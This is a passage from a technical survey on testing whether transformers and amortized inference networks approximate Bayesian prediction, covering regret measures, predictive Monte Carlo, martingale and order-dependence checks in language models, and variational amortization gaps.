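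In the second test, one or both letters began to follow new transition probabilities after 256 symbols, with no signal to either predictor. For the optimal predictor, two changes must cause exactly twice as much extra loss as one. The transformer's extra loss from two changes was 0.350 bits per symbol, against a prediction of 0.345, which is twice its measured loss from one change. Only the factor of two came from theory. Feder and Urbanke point out that any predictor that treats the two letters separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling. The transformer's regret curves are stronger evidence, because they stayed close to the optimal predictor's before and after the change.

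The third test covered predictions made just after a symbol appears for the first time, when the context contains no example of what follows it. With a shared base, other symbols still provide evidence. After 64 symbols in one such setting, the optimal predictor saved 0.799 bits compared with a uniform guess, and the transformer saved 0.793. With a uniform base, other symbols provide no evidence, and the transformer trained on that source correctly guessed almost uniformly.

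The last test measured when it helps to use the order of the symbols, for instance by predicting that B will follow A because it did so before. Feder and Urbanke compared two transformers, one of which was trained on shuffled sequences and so could learn only frequencies. Where order mattered, using it improved the transformer's predictions by 0.263 bits after 64 symbols and the optimal predictor's by 0.262. Where order carried no information, looking for patterns in it made both predict worse, as the theory requires. But after 32 symbols the penalty was 0.06 to 0.07 bits for the transformers, about twice the optimal predictor's 0.03.

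### Comparing whole posteriors

Scientists often want a full account of a model's hidden parameters, even though a good forecast of the next observation does not require one. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to read a data set and draw samples from the posterior over a model's parameters. They compared 1,000 of these samples with samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a widely trusted form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, or with the exact posterior where a formula existed.

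Samples alone do not give a log loss, so the researchers needed other measures of distance. One uses a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart, scoring 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it separates them perfectly. On 50 synthetic data sets, the transformers averaged 0.66 for regression-type models, 0.57 for factor analysis (which explains many measurements by a few hidden causes) and 0.83 for clustering models. The best of several variational methods, which fit a simpler distribution to each posterior, scored 0.71, 0.99 and 0.99 on the same three types. Clustering is harder because the cluster labels are interchangeable, which gives the posterior several separate peaks.

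Reuter and colleagues also used 17 real data sets, where the scores were 0.65, 0.75 and 0.88. Even on real data, the reference samples target the same model's posterior, so the difference reflects approximation error and any error in the reference sampler, not mismatch error. The measures sometimes ranked the methods differently. For factor analysis on real data, the transformer scored better on the classifier measure, but its samples were more than twice as far from the reference as the best variational method's in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of samples must move to match the other. The researchers suspect a numerical problem in computing that distance. With 20 or 50 parameters, the transformers no longer outperformed the other methods.

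### Choices that change the result

Squared error is not enough to assess a model's confidence, because it depends only on the point prediction. Under squared error, Wakayama and Suzuki's "Bayes gap" is the average squared distance between the network's answer and the posterior mean. If two weather models both predict 20 degrees, one with a margin of 1 degree and the other with a margin of 5, their squared error is the same even if one is badly overconfident, whereas log loss penalizes the wrong margin.

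Log loss can be difficult to use with extreme values. For exponential data with an unknown rate, the exact predictive distribution is heavy-tailed. Mikulik and colleagues left their two tasks with such data out of their plots of training progress because estimating the KL divergence caused numerical problems.

Researchers can also measure the gap in extra examples. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to predict random wavy curves from noisy points, and measured how many more points a network needed than the optimal predictor to reach the same squared error. The network needed almost no extra points to reach modest accuracy, but often needed 1.5 times as many as the optimal predictor to reach high accuracy. When the learning curve is nearly flat, a small gap in error can mean a large gap in examples. They trained the networks on contexts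 of up to 50 points but tested them on up to 100, so part of the inefficiency may come from unfamiliar context lengths.

Feder and Urbanke made a similar comparison for pairs with a known code. In one setting, the optimal predictor needed 725 symbols to reach a regret of 0.1 bits, and the transformer needed 862. The two needed the same number of symbols in six of twelve comparisons, and in the other six they differed by one step of the test grid, or about 20%.

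The choice of test sequences matters most for interpreting the gap. The gap is guaranteed to be nonnegative only when averaged over the full training mixture. On a fixed task, a flawed network can beat the optimal predictor. For example, the counting network with a marker weight of 1 is too confident after a single flip, and its gap there averages 0.025 bits over the uniform mint. The gap is 0.12 bits on fair coins, but −0.16 bits on coins of bias 0.99, because a confident prediction is usually right on those coins.

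Feder and Urbanke found such a case when they trained a network only on coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8 and tested it on coins of bias 0.4. After 256 flips, the optimal predictor assigns almost all its probability to a bias of 0.2 and has a regret of 0.151 bits. The network had a regret of only 0.130 bits, because its failure to imitate the optimal predictor exactly happened to improve its predictions. Tests at fixed settings help locate errors, but a small or negative gap in them is not evidence of accurate inference. In the table of structured sources, only the rows for hidden codes and mixed families average over a full training mixture.

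### How far artificial sources resemble language

One objection is that we can learn little about large language models from coins and small Markov chains. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that even if an ideal predictor infers hidden causes in a specified mixture, this does not prove that arbitrary natural-language prompts trigger Bayesian inference. Feder and Urbanke's largest network had 26 million parameters, and their largest alphabet had 64 symbols. They add that a model has no optimal predictor to imitate if its training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources.

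Results may not even carry over from one artificial task to another. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) gave transformers pairs of numbers from 0 to 15 that came either from a rotation, which adds a fixed amount and wraps around, or from an arbitrary one-to-one pairing. After three pairs that fit a rotation, the exact probability of a rotation is 0.995. A small transformer learned the task fairly well, with an average entropy error of 0.12 bits. When they replaced the numbers with symbols whose meaning changed in every sequence, and supplied a key, the error rose to 1.28 bits. Enlarging the network 112-fold did not help. The statistical problem was the same in both versions, so we can't infer much from a small gap in one about a network that receives the evidence in another form.

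Artificial sources are useful because they provide an exact answer to compare a model's predictions with. Agarwal and colleagues argue that nobody knows the true posterior for natural-language tasks, so good performance on them cannot show whether a model is doing Bayesian computation or using a learned shortcut. Experiments with artificial sources can show what a given architecture can learn and where its errors tend to fall, but not how often a language model makes the same errors.

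Researchers can test language models directly on artificial tasks, but the results are hard to interpret. When Dalal and colleagues did this, the models' probabilities shifted in the right direction, but the calibration gap was about 55 times larger than that of the purpose-trained transformer. They call this figure directional because they could see only the five most probable next tokens and took few samples. A more fundamental problem is that the reference was the optimal predictor for the experimenters' mixture, not for the text on which the models had trained, so the gap combines approximation error with mismatch error.

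Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) addressed the objection in *Learning to Learn a Language* by testing a network trained on artificial data on real text. They trained the 300-million-parameter network only on sequences from random artificial systems, with a new system for each sequence, then tested it on Wikipedia in six languages with its weights fixed. After a million bytes of context, its loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language, compared with eight for a uniform guess. It also compressed computer code to 1.54 bits per byte, against 1.82 for PPMd, a strong conventional compression program. In-context learning from artificial sources can therefore extend to real text. But the optimal predictor for this training mixture is too complex to compute, so the experiment can't measure the gap, and it does not show that models trained on ordinary text learn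 in the same way.

Feder and Urbanke's tests also suggest experiments on language models that do not require the exact posterior. If the analogy holds, a model should continue to incur extra loss on text outside its training distribution, however long the prompt, and should adapt slowly when the source changes partway through. Other methods infer the prior a network appears to use from its predictions, so they can be used even when nobody can compute the optimum.

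## Recovering the prior and posterior a network acts on

Two models can make the same prediction from different priors and posteriors. Aswadi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression problem. A model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise, and is given one example, x₁ = x₂ = y = 1. This shows only that the coefficients add up to about 1. Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior has one peak, at (0.5, 0.5). A "spike-and-slab" prior gives each coefficient a high probability of being zero, so the most likely coefficient pairs are close to (1, 0) and (0, 1). That posterior has two peaks, but its mean is also (0.5, 0.5).

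For a new case with inputs 1 and −1, both models predict an average y of 0. The Gaussian prior makes values near 0 the most likely, while the spike-and-slab prior gives two peaks, one on each side of 0. Comparing only the average predictions would not reveal this difference.

Two predictors can have the same log loss on the next coin flip even if they hold different beliefs about the coin. Suppose one is certain that the coin is fair and the other considers every bias equally likely. Both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first flip. But the certain predictor gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/4, while the uncertain one gives it 1/3, because it would raise its forecast to 2/3 after the first head. We therefore have to look at how a network's forecasts change along a sequence to find out what they imply about the task.

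### Predictive Monte Carlo

Predictive Monte Carlo recovers the prior and posterior a network acts on by letting the network continue a sequence many times. The statisticians Sandra Fortini and Sonia Petrone introduced the technique in 2020, and Aswadi and colleagues applied it to transformers trained on known mixtures.

1. Give the network the observed flips as its context.
2. Draw the next flip at random, using the probability that the network gives to heads, and add the result to the context.
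3. Repeat this until the continuation is long. Aswadi and colleagues used 450 flips.
4. Calculate the share of heads in the completed sequence. This is one draw of the coin's bias.
5. Return to the original context and repeat the whole process. They collected 1,000 draws.

The spread of the draws is the posterior implied by the network's predictions. Starting from an empty context gives the implied prior.

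The optimal predictor for the uniform mint shows why this works. From an empty context, its first simulated flip is equally likely to be heads or tails. If it is heads, the predicted probability of heads on the next flip rises to 2/3. Later flips change the forecast less and less, so the share of heads settles, but at a different value in each continuation. These values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is the mint's flat prior. Starting from 5 heads in 32 flips, they follow the posterior, Beta(6, 28). The trained network's draws closely matched the exact prior and the exact posterior for each of nine contexts.

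Because continuations have to be finite, the recovered posterior would be slightly too narrow even with the exact predictor. Stopping 450 flips after this context would give draws with a standard deviation of 0.062 instead of 0.064. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, since 1,000 continuations of 450 flips require 450,000 predictions.

Aswadi and colleagues then tested three richer families of tasks, using networks trained on only eight urns, eight regression problems or four Markov chains.

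| Task family | Hidden task | Estimate from each continuation | Match with the exact posterior, training tasks | Match, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | Shares of 12 colours | Colour frequencies | Close | Close |
| Regression | 8 coefficients | Least-squares fit | Close | None |
| Markov chains | 10-by-10 table of probabilities | Counts of symbol pairs | Looser | Looser |

With an empty context, the draws clustered around the few tasks in the training set instead of spreading over the broad distribution the researchers had picked those tasks from. The networks' implied prior was therefore the one they had trained on. The match was looser for Markov chains, possibly because a network of only about 100,000 weights had to infer their 90 free parameters.

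The method samples from the network's output, so the network must output a full distribution. Earlier studies of in-context regression trained networks on squared error, so those networks produced only a single number. Aswadi and colleagues had theirs predict probabilities for 256 ranges of y instead.

The failure on new regression problems is harder to interpret. The recovered distribution matched neither the posterior based on the eight training tasks nor the one based on the broad distribution. The researchers could not tell whether the network's beliefs differed from both or the method's assumptions did not hold for such contexts.

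### Two checks that need no known optimum

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering a sequence does not change its probability. De Finetti's theorem shows that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden task once and generated every symbol independently from it. If a network's predictions are exchangeable, they therefore imply a prior and a posterior, though these may not be the right ones. For Markov chains, where order matters, the corresponding condition is that sequences with the same first symbol and the same counts of adjacent pairs have the same probability.

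A weaker condition, the martingale property, follows from exchangeability. It requires the expected future prediction to equal the current one when the network generates the intervening data itself. After 5 heads in 32 flips, the optimal predictor for the uniform mint gives heads a probability of 6/34. Another head would raise this to 7/35, and a tail would lower it to 6/35. The average, weighted by the predictor's own probabilities, is

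(6/34)(7/35) + (28/34)(6/35) = 6/34.

Both conditions concern only the network's own predictions, so researchers can check them without knowing the optimal predictor. But a network can meet both and still have the wrong prior. The counting network with a start-marker weight of 1 forecasts (heads + ½)/(flips + 1). These forecasts satisfy both conditions exactly because they are optimal for a different mint, one that makes more heavily biased coins. Predictive Monte Carlo would reveal the wrong prior, because the draws from an empty context would cluster near 0 and 1.

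A network that doubles the correct log-odds passes the order check, because its forecasts depend only on the counts of heads and tails, but it fails the martingale check. After 5 heads in 32 flips, it gives heads a probability of 4.4%, but its expected forecast after one more flip, calculated from its own probabilities for that flip, is 4.2%.

Predictive Monte Carlo can work under conditions weaker than either of these, as long as the predictions eventually converge. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any such condition for their networks. A match between the recovered distribution and a known posterior is good evidence that the method worked. The conditions matter much more when the posterior is unknown, and they are hard to test. Aswadi and colleagues report that attempts to test one of them on TabPFN, a widely used network for predicting tabular data, have been inconclusive because they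 need so many simulated continuations.

Even networks trained on simple, known tasks can fail the stricter checks. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers trained on bandits, the slot-machine problems that Mikulik and colleagues had also used. In theory, an ideally trained network chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, a strategy called Thompson sampling. The researchers sorted each context by payout, or replaced the payouts with others that had the same average for each option. Neither change should affect a Bayesian's choices. Both changes produced systematic differences in every test, each using 5,000 sampled problems, even where the network earned about as much as Thompson sampling. Two variants of the network that could also predict payouts failed nearly all the martingale checks.

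These results show that the networks are not exact, but not by how much, because a test with 5,000 samples can detect a very small difference. Some of the failures may also come from the tests. The replacement payouts had a different pattern of noise from those in training, and the networks may have handled them badly because of this. One variant also learned to predict the payout of the best option. That payout is higher, on average, than a Bayesian would expect from an option that only might be the best, so feeding it back into the context would break the martingale property even after perfect training. The other variant, which learned to predict the next choice and payout in the sequence, does not have this problem, but it still failed all but two of its martingale checks.

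### Language models on longer continuations

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the martingale check to the language models Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of GPT-3. The paper's motivating example is a clinical trial of 100 patients. Halfway through, a drug company asks a language model to simulate the other 50 patients and uses the result to decide whether to continue. The order of the patients carries no information, so the expected outcome should be the same for patient 51 as for patient 100. If the expected outcome drifts as the model conditions on its own simulated patients, the decision depends partly on how many patients the company simulates.

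In the main experiment, the researchers gave each model a prompt listing up to 100 coin flips, described as independent with a fixed but unknown probability. They sampled 200 continuations for each setting and checked whether the early and later flips in them differed by more than an exact Bayesian predictor would produce by chance. Most models passed when the continuations were half as long as the context, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures became more frequent at twice the length of the context. At ten times the length, which the researchers could test only on Llama 2 and Mistral, the simulated flips drifted steadily towards 1.

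The models did worse with numbers drawn from a bell curve. For a mean of −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the martingale check, even on short continuations. GPT-3.5 was overconfident in a way that the martingale check alone did not detect. Its simulated numbers had a variance of only 0.71, but the prompt gave the true variance as 1, and a Bayesian's predictions must have a variance greater than 1 because the mean is also uncertain.

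Falck and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models in the group trained to follow instructions, generally performed worst. This is suggestive, but the comparison involves few models, and they also differed in other ways. Small errors also accumulate over long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, 63% of 100-step continuations will contain at least one. The researchers kept most of their continuations short for this reason. Predictive Monte Carlo needs long continuations, so accumulated error is a serious obstacle to using it on language models.

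The paper concludes that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but it is safer to conclude only that the models did not predict the flips as a Bayesian who accepted that they were exchangeable would. A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence, and sampling a continuation means conditioning that distribution on the text so far. In real text, later items in a list often differ from earlier ones, so even the optimal predictor for a mixture of texts might expect some drift. The drift is an error for independent coin flips, but it could be mismatch error rather than approximation error.

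In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on ordinary multiple-choice questions by asking Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question many times within one context. Its answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. Starting the list of answers with a few the model had given independently reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

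Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures cast doubt on their view that the stable probabilities are the model's real belief. On commonsense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when it produced a list of answers from scratch. The format changed the answers, and the model may have become stable partly by copying its earlier ones. Less drift did not reliably improve calibration. Five starting answers raised the calibration error on the commonsense questions from 0.13 to 0.20, but lowered it from 0.18 to 0.13 on a test of general knowledge.

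### The cost of order dependence

Order can be tested without simulating anything: a researcher shuffles the examples in the prompt and compares the predictions. Language models often give different ones. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept this and ask how much log loss it costs. Write b for the exact forecast, q_g for the model's forecast when the examples appear in order g, and q̄ for the average of these forecasts over all orders. Then

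average of KL(b ‖ q_g) = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J.

The left-hand side is the gap for a typical single ordering. The right-hand side is the gap that remains after averaging plus J, the additional gap from relying on one ordering. J is never negative because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

Suppose the exact probability of heads is 0.176 and a model gives 0.12 for one order of the flips and 0.24 for another. The average gap is 0.018 bits. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.18 and removes almost all of this gap. If the model gives 0.12 and 0.13 instead, averaging reduces the gap only from 0.0160 to 0.0158 bits, because both forecasts are too extreme in the same direction. Averaging over orders therefore removes errors that vary with the order but does little to reduce overconfidence shared across orders.

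Chlon and colleagues measured the gap for two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. After 256 coin flips, it was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four possible symbols, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. For these measurements, the researchers mixed 1% of a uniform guess into each forecast to avoid probabilities near zero.

Short contexts test Bayesian behaviour better than a context of 256 flips, where the prior hardly matters. After four flips, the models' order-averaged forecasts were much closer to a Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequency. They were about as close to the (heads + 1)/(flips + 2) rule, which is Bayesian under a flat prior, as to that forecast. The models' forecasts therefore adjust for small samples roughly as Bayesian forecasts would, but we cannot tell from this comparison which prior the models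 use.

The researchers trace the order effect to positional encoding, the information a transformer receives about each symbol's place in the sequence. They restarted the position numbers within each example in a prompt, so that Qwen2.5 7B no longer received the examples' absolute positions. The variance of its predictions across orderings fell by a factor of about 21, but its log loss rose by about 3%, so making the model less sensitive to order did not make it more accurate. In a control task where the first example did matter, the same change raised the loss more than fivefold.

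Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on coin flips, using four kinds of positional encoding or none. Reordering the flips had a slight effect on the transformers with an encoding, and none beyond rounding error on those without. Across 200 flips, the loss with an encoding exceeded that of a Bayesian reference by about 0.002 bits per flip when averaged over orders, and by 0.005 to 0.010 bits per flip for the worst order sampled.

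They conclude that order dependence comes from the encoding and not from the architecture, but their experiment does not establish this. Their network without an encoding was designed so that it could not respond to order, so the experiment shows only that an encoding is enough to cause the effect. In most language models, each position can draw only on earlier ones, which also conveys order. To make their own networks insensitive to order, Chen and colleagues had to remove this restriction as well as the positional encoding. Sorting the context then had no effect, but the networks still failed the tests with replaced payouts and the martingale checks.

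The benefit of averaging over orders varied widely in practical tests. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced the log loss by only 0.3%. On multiple-choice versions of school mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders reduced it by 3%. The largest effect came when the models answered factual questions from retrieved passages. Averaging over orders of the passages reduced the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 0.014 for Llama 3.1 8B.

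### What order dependence rules out

One clear case in which shuffling the examples changes a network's prediction, even though their order carries no information, shows that the network is not computing an exact posterior predictive distribution for exchangeable data. The network may still approximate Bayesian inference, and J measures part of the error. Because KL(b ‖ q̄) cannot be negative, the gap for a typical order is at least J. Researchers can estimate J from actual outcomes, without knowing the optimal predictor. On the factual questions, Qwen2.5 7B with a single order of the passages was therefore at least 0.15 bits per token worse than the best predictor that ignores order, assuming that the order was irrelevant.

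This is only a minimum, since J does not include errors common to all orders. On the mathematics problems, averaging over eight orders lowered the calibration error only from 0.320 to 0.310. The title's claim that language models are Bayesian "in expectation" is therefore too strong in general. Averaging brings them closer to the Bayesian answer, but how much closer depends on the model and the task.

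A small gap also does not guarantee stable predictions. Chlon and colleagues prove that the gap limits how much predictions can vary between orders, but the limit is loose. With an average gap of 0.02 bits, the forecasts for two random orders could typically differ by as much as 17 percentage points.

Order dependence also limits what predictive Monte Carlo can recover. If reordering the examples changes the prediction, the same evidence yields more than one posterior. Repeating the procedure with the context in several orders would show how much the recovered posterior depends on order.

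## Tracing an error to its cause

A measured gap shows how much worse a network performs than the optimal predictor, but not why. Several faults can produce the same overconfident forecast, and they need different remedies. For example, more training helps a network that has not finished learning, but not one that has already learned the wrong mixture perfectly. The table lists seven possible causes, roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

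| Cause | What it predicts | Test that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| A loss that rewards something else | Forecasts stay wrong even when training reaches the lowest possible loss | Work out the best answer under that loss, then retrain with log loss |
| Mismatch | The optimal predictor for the training mixture makes the same error | Run that predictor on the same cases, or add such cases to the mixture |
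| Wrong learned prior | The gap is largest in short contexts and fades as data accumulate | Recover the implied prior from an empty context |
| Unfinished training | The gap is still falling, often last in the hardest cases | Train for longer |
| Too little capacity | Longer training stops helping | Enlarge the network without changing its design |
| Architectural bias | Networks of one design share the error, whatever their size | Change the design, or vary something that the exact answer ignores |
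| Sharing one network across all data sets | The error shrinks when the answer has to fit only one data set | Optimize the answer separately for each data set |

Unusual test data alone don't prove that mismatch caused an error. Chaudhry and Gadkari tested their classifier on larger shifts that were outside its training mixture, but the error came almost entirely from the network. The correlation between the network's log-odds and the true log-likelihood ratio fell from about 0.86 to 0.57. Its accuracy on the larger shifts levelled off during training, so more of the same training would probably not have helped.

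A wrong learned prior is easy to recognize because data gradually outweigh it. For the counting network with the wrong start-marker weight, the error almost disappears within 32 flips. A network that doubles the correct log-odds never recovers. On a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, it eventually gives heads a probability of 84%, and its excess loss remains 0.095 bits per flip however long the context. Both networks are overconfident after a single head, so distinguishing them requires longer contexts. The error from a mismatched prior also fades with more data, but in that case the optimal predictor makes the same error.

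### More training, a larger network or a different design

Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, give an example of hard cases improving last. They trained a transformer to estimate the 100 coefficients of a linear relationship, many of which could be zero, and scored how closely its estimates matched the true coefficients, with 1 being perfect. After 100 passes through the training tasks, the score was above 0.85 when up to 60% of the coefficients were zero. The network did worse on problems with more zeros at that point, but by 500 passes it had come close to Lasso, a standard method for such problems. A researcher who stopped at 100 passes might have concluded that the design could not handle problems with many zeros.

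Feder and Urbanke's networks for pairs with a hidden code showed the opposite pattern. Four times as much training closed little of the two-layer networks' gap, while the larger networks had almost no gap.

Hülskamp and colleagues looked for the same causes without knowing the optimum, by training several copies of a network on different data. As the number of training data sets grew, the average loss approached that of a reference network trained on far more data, at about the rate theory predicts for errors due to limited data. But beyond about 10,000 training data sets, the share of test cases on which two copies chose different classes fell only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Enlarging the network sixfold reduced disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9%. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with imperfect optimization, possibly combined with limits of the design.

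Disagreement reveals only errors that differ between copies. If the design causes the error, the copies can all agree on the same wrong answer.

Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, studies a systematic error in neural processes. A neural process encodes each observation separately, averages the codes and makes its forecast from the average. Under a known Gaussian process prior, the exact variance of a forecast depends on the locations of the observations but not on their values. The variance the neural process predicts depends on both, because the average mixes locations and values.

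Young kept the locations fixed, redrew the values many times and recorded how much the network's predicted variance changed. The exact variance would not have changed. As the context grew from 5 to 1,000 observations, the part of the variation due to measurement noise fell from 0.015 to 0.0008, but the part due to the curve itself stayed near 0.21, so more data do not remove this error. The test works only if we know what the exact answer does not depend on. Young notes that if the properties of the curves also varied between tasks, the observed values could provide information about the variance.

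Averaging can also discard information. In Young's smallest example, observations at 0.10 and 0.90 produce the same average code as observations at 0.45 and 0.55. The exact posterior variance of the hidden quantity is 0.30 for the widely spaced pair and 0.94 for the close pair, so no single answer can be right for both. Averaging products of the features keeps that information. In a calculation with three features and 500 observations, this made the gap 50 times smaller.

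### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

Variational inference replaces an exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separate two costs of doing this with a shared network. Let p be the exact posterior for one data set, q* the closest member of the family, and q the member that the network chooses. Then

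approximation gap = KL(q* ‖ p)

amortization gap = KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p).

The approximation gap is the error that comes from using the simpler family. It is narrower than approximation error, which covers every way a trained model differs from the optimal predictor. The amortization gap is the additional error that comes from using one network for every data set. It is also narrower than what Hülskamp and colleagues call amortization error.

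Suppose the exact posterior for two quantities is a bell curve centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The simpler family contains only bell curves in which the quantities are independent. Its closest member has a standard deviation of 0.6 for each quantity, and the approximation gap is −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the network produces this curve but centres it 0.3 too high for one quantity, the amortization gap is 0.125 nats. Optimizing the curve for this data set alone would remove the amortization gap but leave the approximation gap.

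In this example, the choice of loss also causes overconfidence. Even the closest member's 95% ranges contain the true value only 76% of the time. KL(q ‖ p) heavily penalizes putting probability where the posterior has little, so it favors narrow distributions. If the researcher instead minimized KL(p ‖ q), the direction that corresponds to log loss, the same family would give both quantities the correct standard deviation of 1.

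Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, which learn to generate images from hidden quantities and use a second network, the encoder, to infer those quantities from an image. To find q*, they optimized the answer separately for each image. The results for a family of independent bell curves were:

| Images | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
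| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified colour photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap from 4.22 to 3.09 nats for clothing and from 1.34 to 1.11 for digits. Limited capacity is therefore one cause of the gap, and unfinished training or a biased design can also cause it. A large gap shows that the error comes from the shared network, but further tests are needed to find out why.

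The total of the two gaps can be misleading about the source of an improvement. In another experiment, the researchers trained very simple encoders for a fixed image generator, so the exact posteriors could not change. A more flexible family reduced the total from 45.1 to 13.3 nats. Almost all of this improvement was in the amortization gap, because the family's extra parameters also gave the encoder more capacity. The approximation gap, which reflects the fit to the shape of the posterior, fell only from 1.91 to 0.43 nats.

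Too much capacity can also cause errors on new data. In *Amortized Inference Regularization*, Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018) restrained the encoder by adding noise to its input during training. On test images, the sum of the two gaps fell from 8.5 to 6.3 nats for handwritten digits and from 28.9 to 23.4 for silhouettes of objects, but rose slightly for characters from many alphabets. Comparing the gap on training and test cases helps to show whether a larger network is likely to reduce errors.

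Optimizing case by case can also show whether a network's answer is still useful on unfamiliar data. In *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026), a network infers the rules that generate a fractal from an image of it, and an optimizer then refines the answer. The network's unrefined answers were worse on fractals from outside the training distribution, but refinement clearly improved them. When only the fractals' location had changed, 30 steps of refinement beat an optimizer with random starting points and twice the time in 208 of 256 cases. This advantage faded when the shapes were new.

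A network that predicts the next symbol has no separate q to optimize, so a comparable test is to fine-tune a copy on one kind of context and see whether its gap on those contexts closes. Researchers would have to select the training sequences by their visible contexts, not by their hidden tasks. A copy fine-tuned only on fair coins would learn that every coin is fair and improve by changing its prior rather than by inferring better.

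### How large an error a small average allows

All of these faults can remain hidden in a good average. Let P(c) be the frequency of context c in training, and g(c) the KL divergence from the optimal predictor's forecast to the network's in that context. Apart from a constant, training with log loss minimizes the average gap, e = Σ P(c) g(c). Now consider a regime, meaning any set of contexts, that occurs with probability p. If its average gap is g_R and the average gap elsewhere is g_rest, then

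e = p · g_R + (1 − p) · g_rest ≥ p · g_R, and therefore g_R ≤ e/p.

The inequality holds because g_rest cannot be negative.

If the gap averages 0.01 bits, it can reach 0.1 bits in a regime with probability 0.1, the same gap that results from forecasting 68% when the correct forecast is 50%. In a regime with probability 0.001, it can reach 10 bits, enough for a network to assign a probability of about one in a thousand to something practically certain.

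The bound permits such errors but does not show that they occur. For an error to be as large as the bound allows, the network would have to be perfect everywhere else. Networks also use the same weights in common and rare contexts, so a network that learns to count heads and tails from common sequences may handle rare ones well. Only measurements can show whether errors are concentrated in short contexts, rare tasks or heavy-tailed cases.

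The bound applies to the divergence between forecasts, not to the extra log loss on a chosen task. The extra loss can be negative on some tasks, and these gains can offset losses on others, so the extra loss on a bad task can exceed e/p.

Also, p is the regime's probability in training, and the regime may be much more common in use. If a regime with a 10-bit gap makes up a thousandth of the training contexts but a tenth of the cases in use, it adds one bit to the average loss in use. Hülskamp and colleagues account for this with a "transport" term, the covariance between how much more common a task is in use than in training and how badly the network does on it. The term is zero if the network does equally well on every task, however much the frequencies change.

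### Simulations with varied tasks and noise

Shreshtth and colleagues tested how well amortized inference works on more varied tasks and with different kinds of noise. They compared Deep Sets, which encodes each observation separately and adds up the encodings, with the Set Transformer, which uses attention. Each network took a data set as input and estimated the 20 coefficients of a linear relationship.

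In one experiment, the coefficients came from a fixed collection of 5, 10 or 50 possible lists, and each data set had 10 to 30 observations. The table shows the squared error summed over the coefficients and, for the networks, how often their 95% ranges contained the true value. Ridge regression, a standard method, handled each data set separately, so it could not learn the lists.

| Possible lists | Ridge: error | Deep Sets: error | Deep Sets: coverage | Set Transformer: error | Set Transformer: coverage |
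|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.03 | 0.25 | 98.0% | 0.04 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 92.8% | 0.10 | 98.0% |
| 50 | 4.82 | 6.24 | 31.5% | 2.37 | 62.3% |

The researchers write that with 50 lists both designs "continue to generalize", but Deep Sets did worse than ridge regression. The networks could have done better, since by a rough calculation the optimal predictor's error is close to zero. Two lists typically differ by about 19 units in their prediction for a single observation, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so ten observations identify the correct list almost with certainty.

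The training and test tasks came from the same mixture, so almost all of the error is approximation error. The networks were also badly overconfident despite this match, although the method used to construct the ranges could explain part of the shortfall in coverage. The experiment does not show whether the networks needed more capacity, more training tasks or more than their 100 passes through the data.

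Another experiment drew the coefficients from a broad bell curve and varied the noise.

| Noise | Deep Sets: error | Deep Sets: coverage | Set Transformer: error | Set Transformer: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 1 | 6.86 | 98.0% | 1.72 | 98.4% |
| Bell curve, standard deviation 3 | 7.17 | 97.4% | 1.56 | 99.1% |
| Skewed (four versions) | 6.78–8.00 | 97.2–97.7% | 1.54–1.73 | 98.6–98.9% |
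| Two clusters, narrower | 7.96 | 97.2% | 2.21 | 97.7% |
| Two clusters, wider | 9.99 | 95.3% | 3.36 | 95.5% |
| Three clusters (two versions) | 7.42–8.00 | 97.0–97.5% | 1.72–1.95 | 98.5–99.0% |

Skewed noise had little effect on the Set Transformer's error, while the wider two-cluster noise roughly doubled it. Shreshtth and colleagues present this as a test of mismatch, but do not clearly state which kinds of noise the training tasks contained. Without the optimal predictor's error for each row, we cannot tell how much of the increase is mismatch error.

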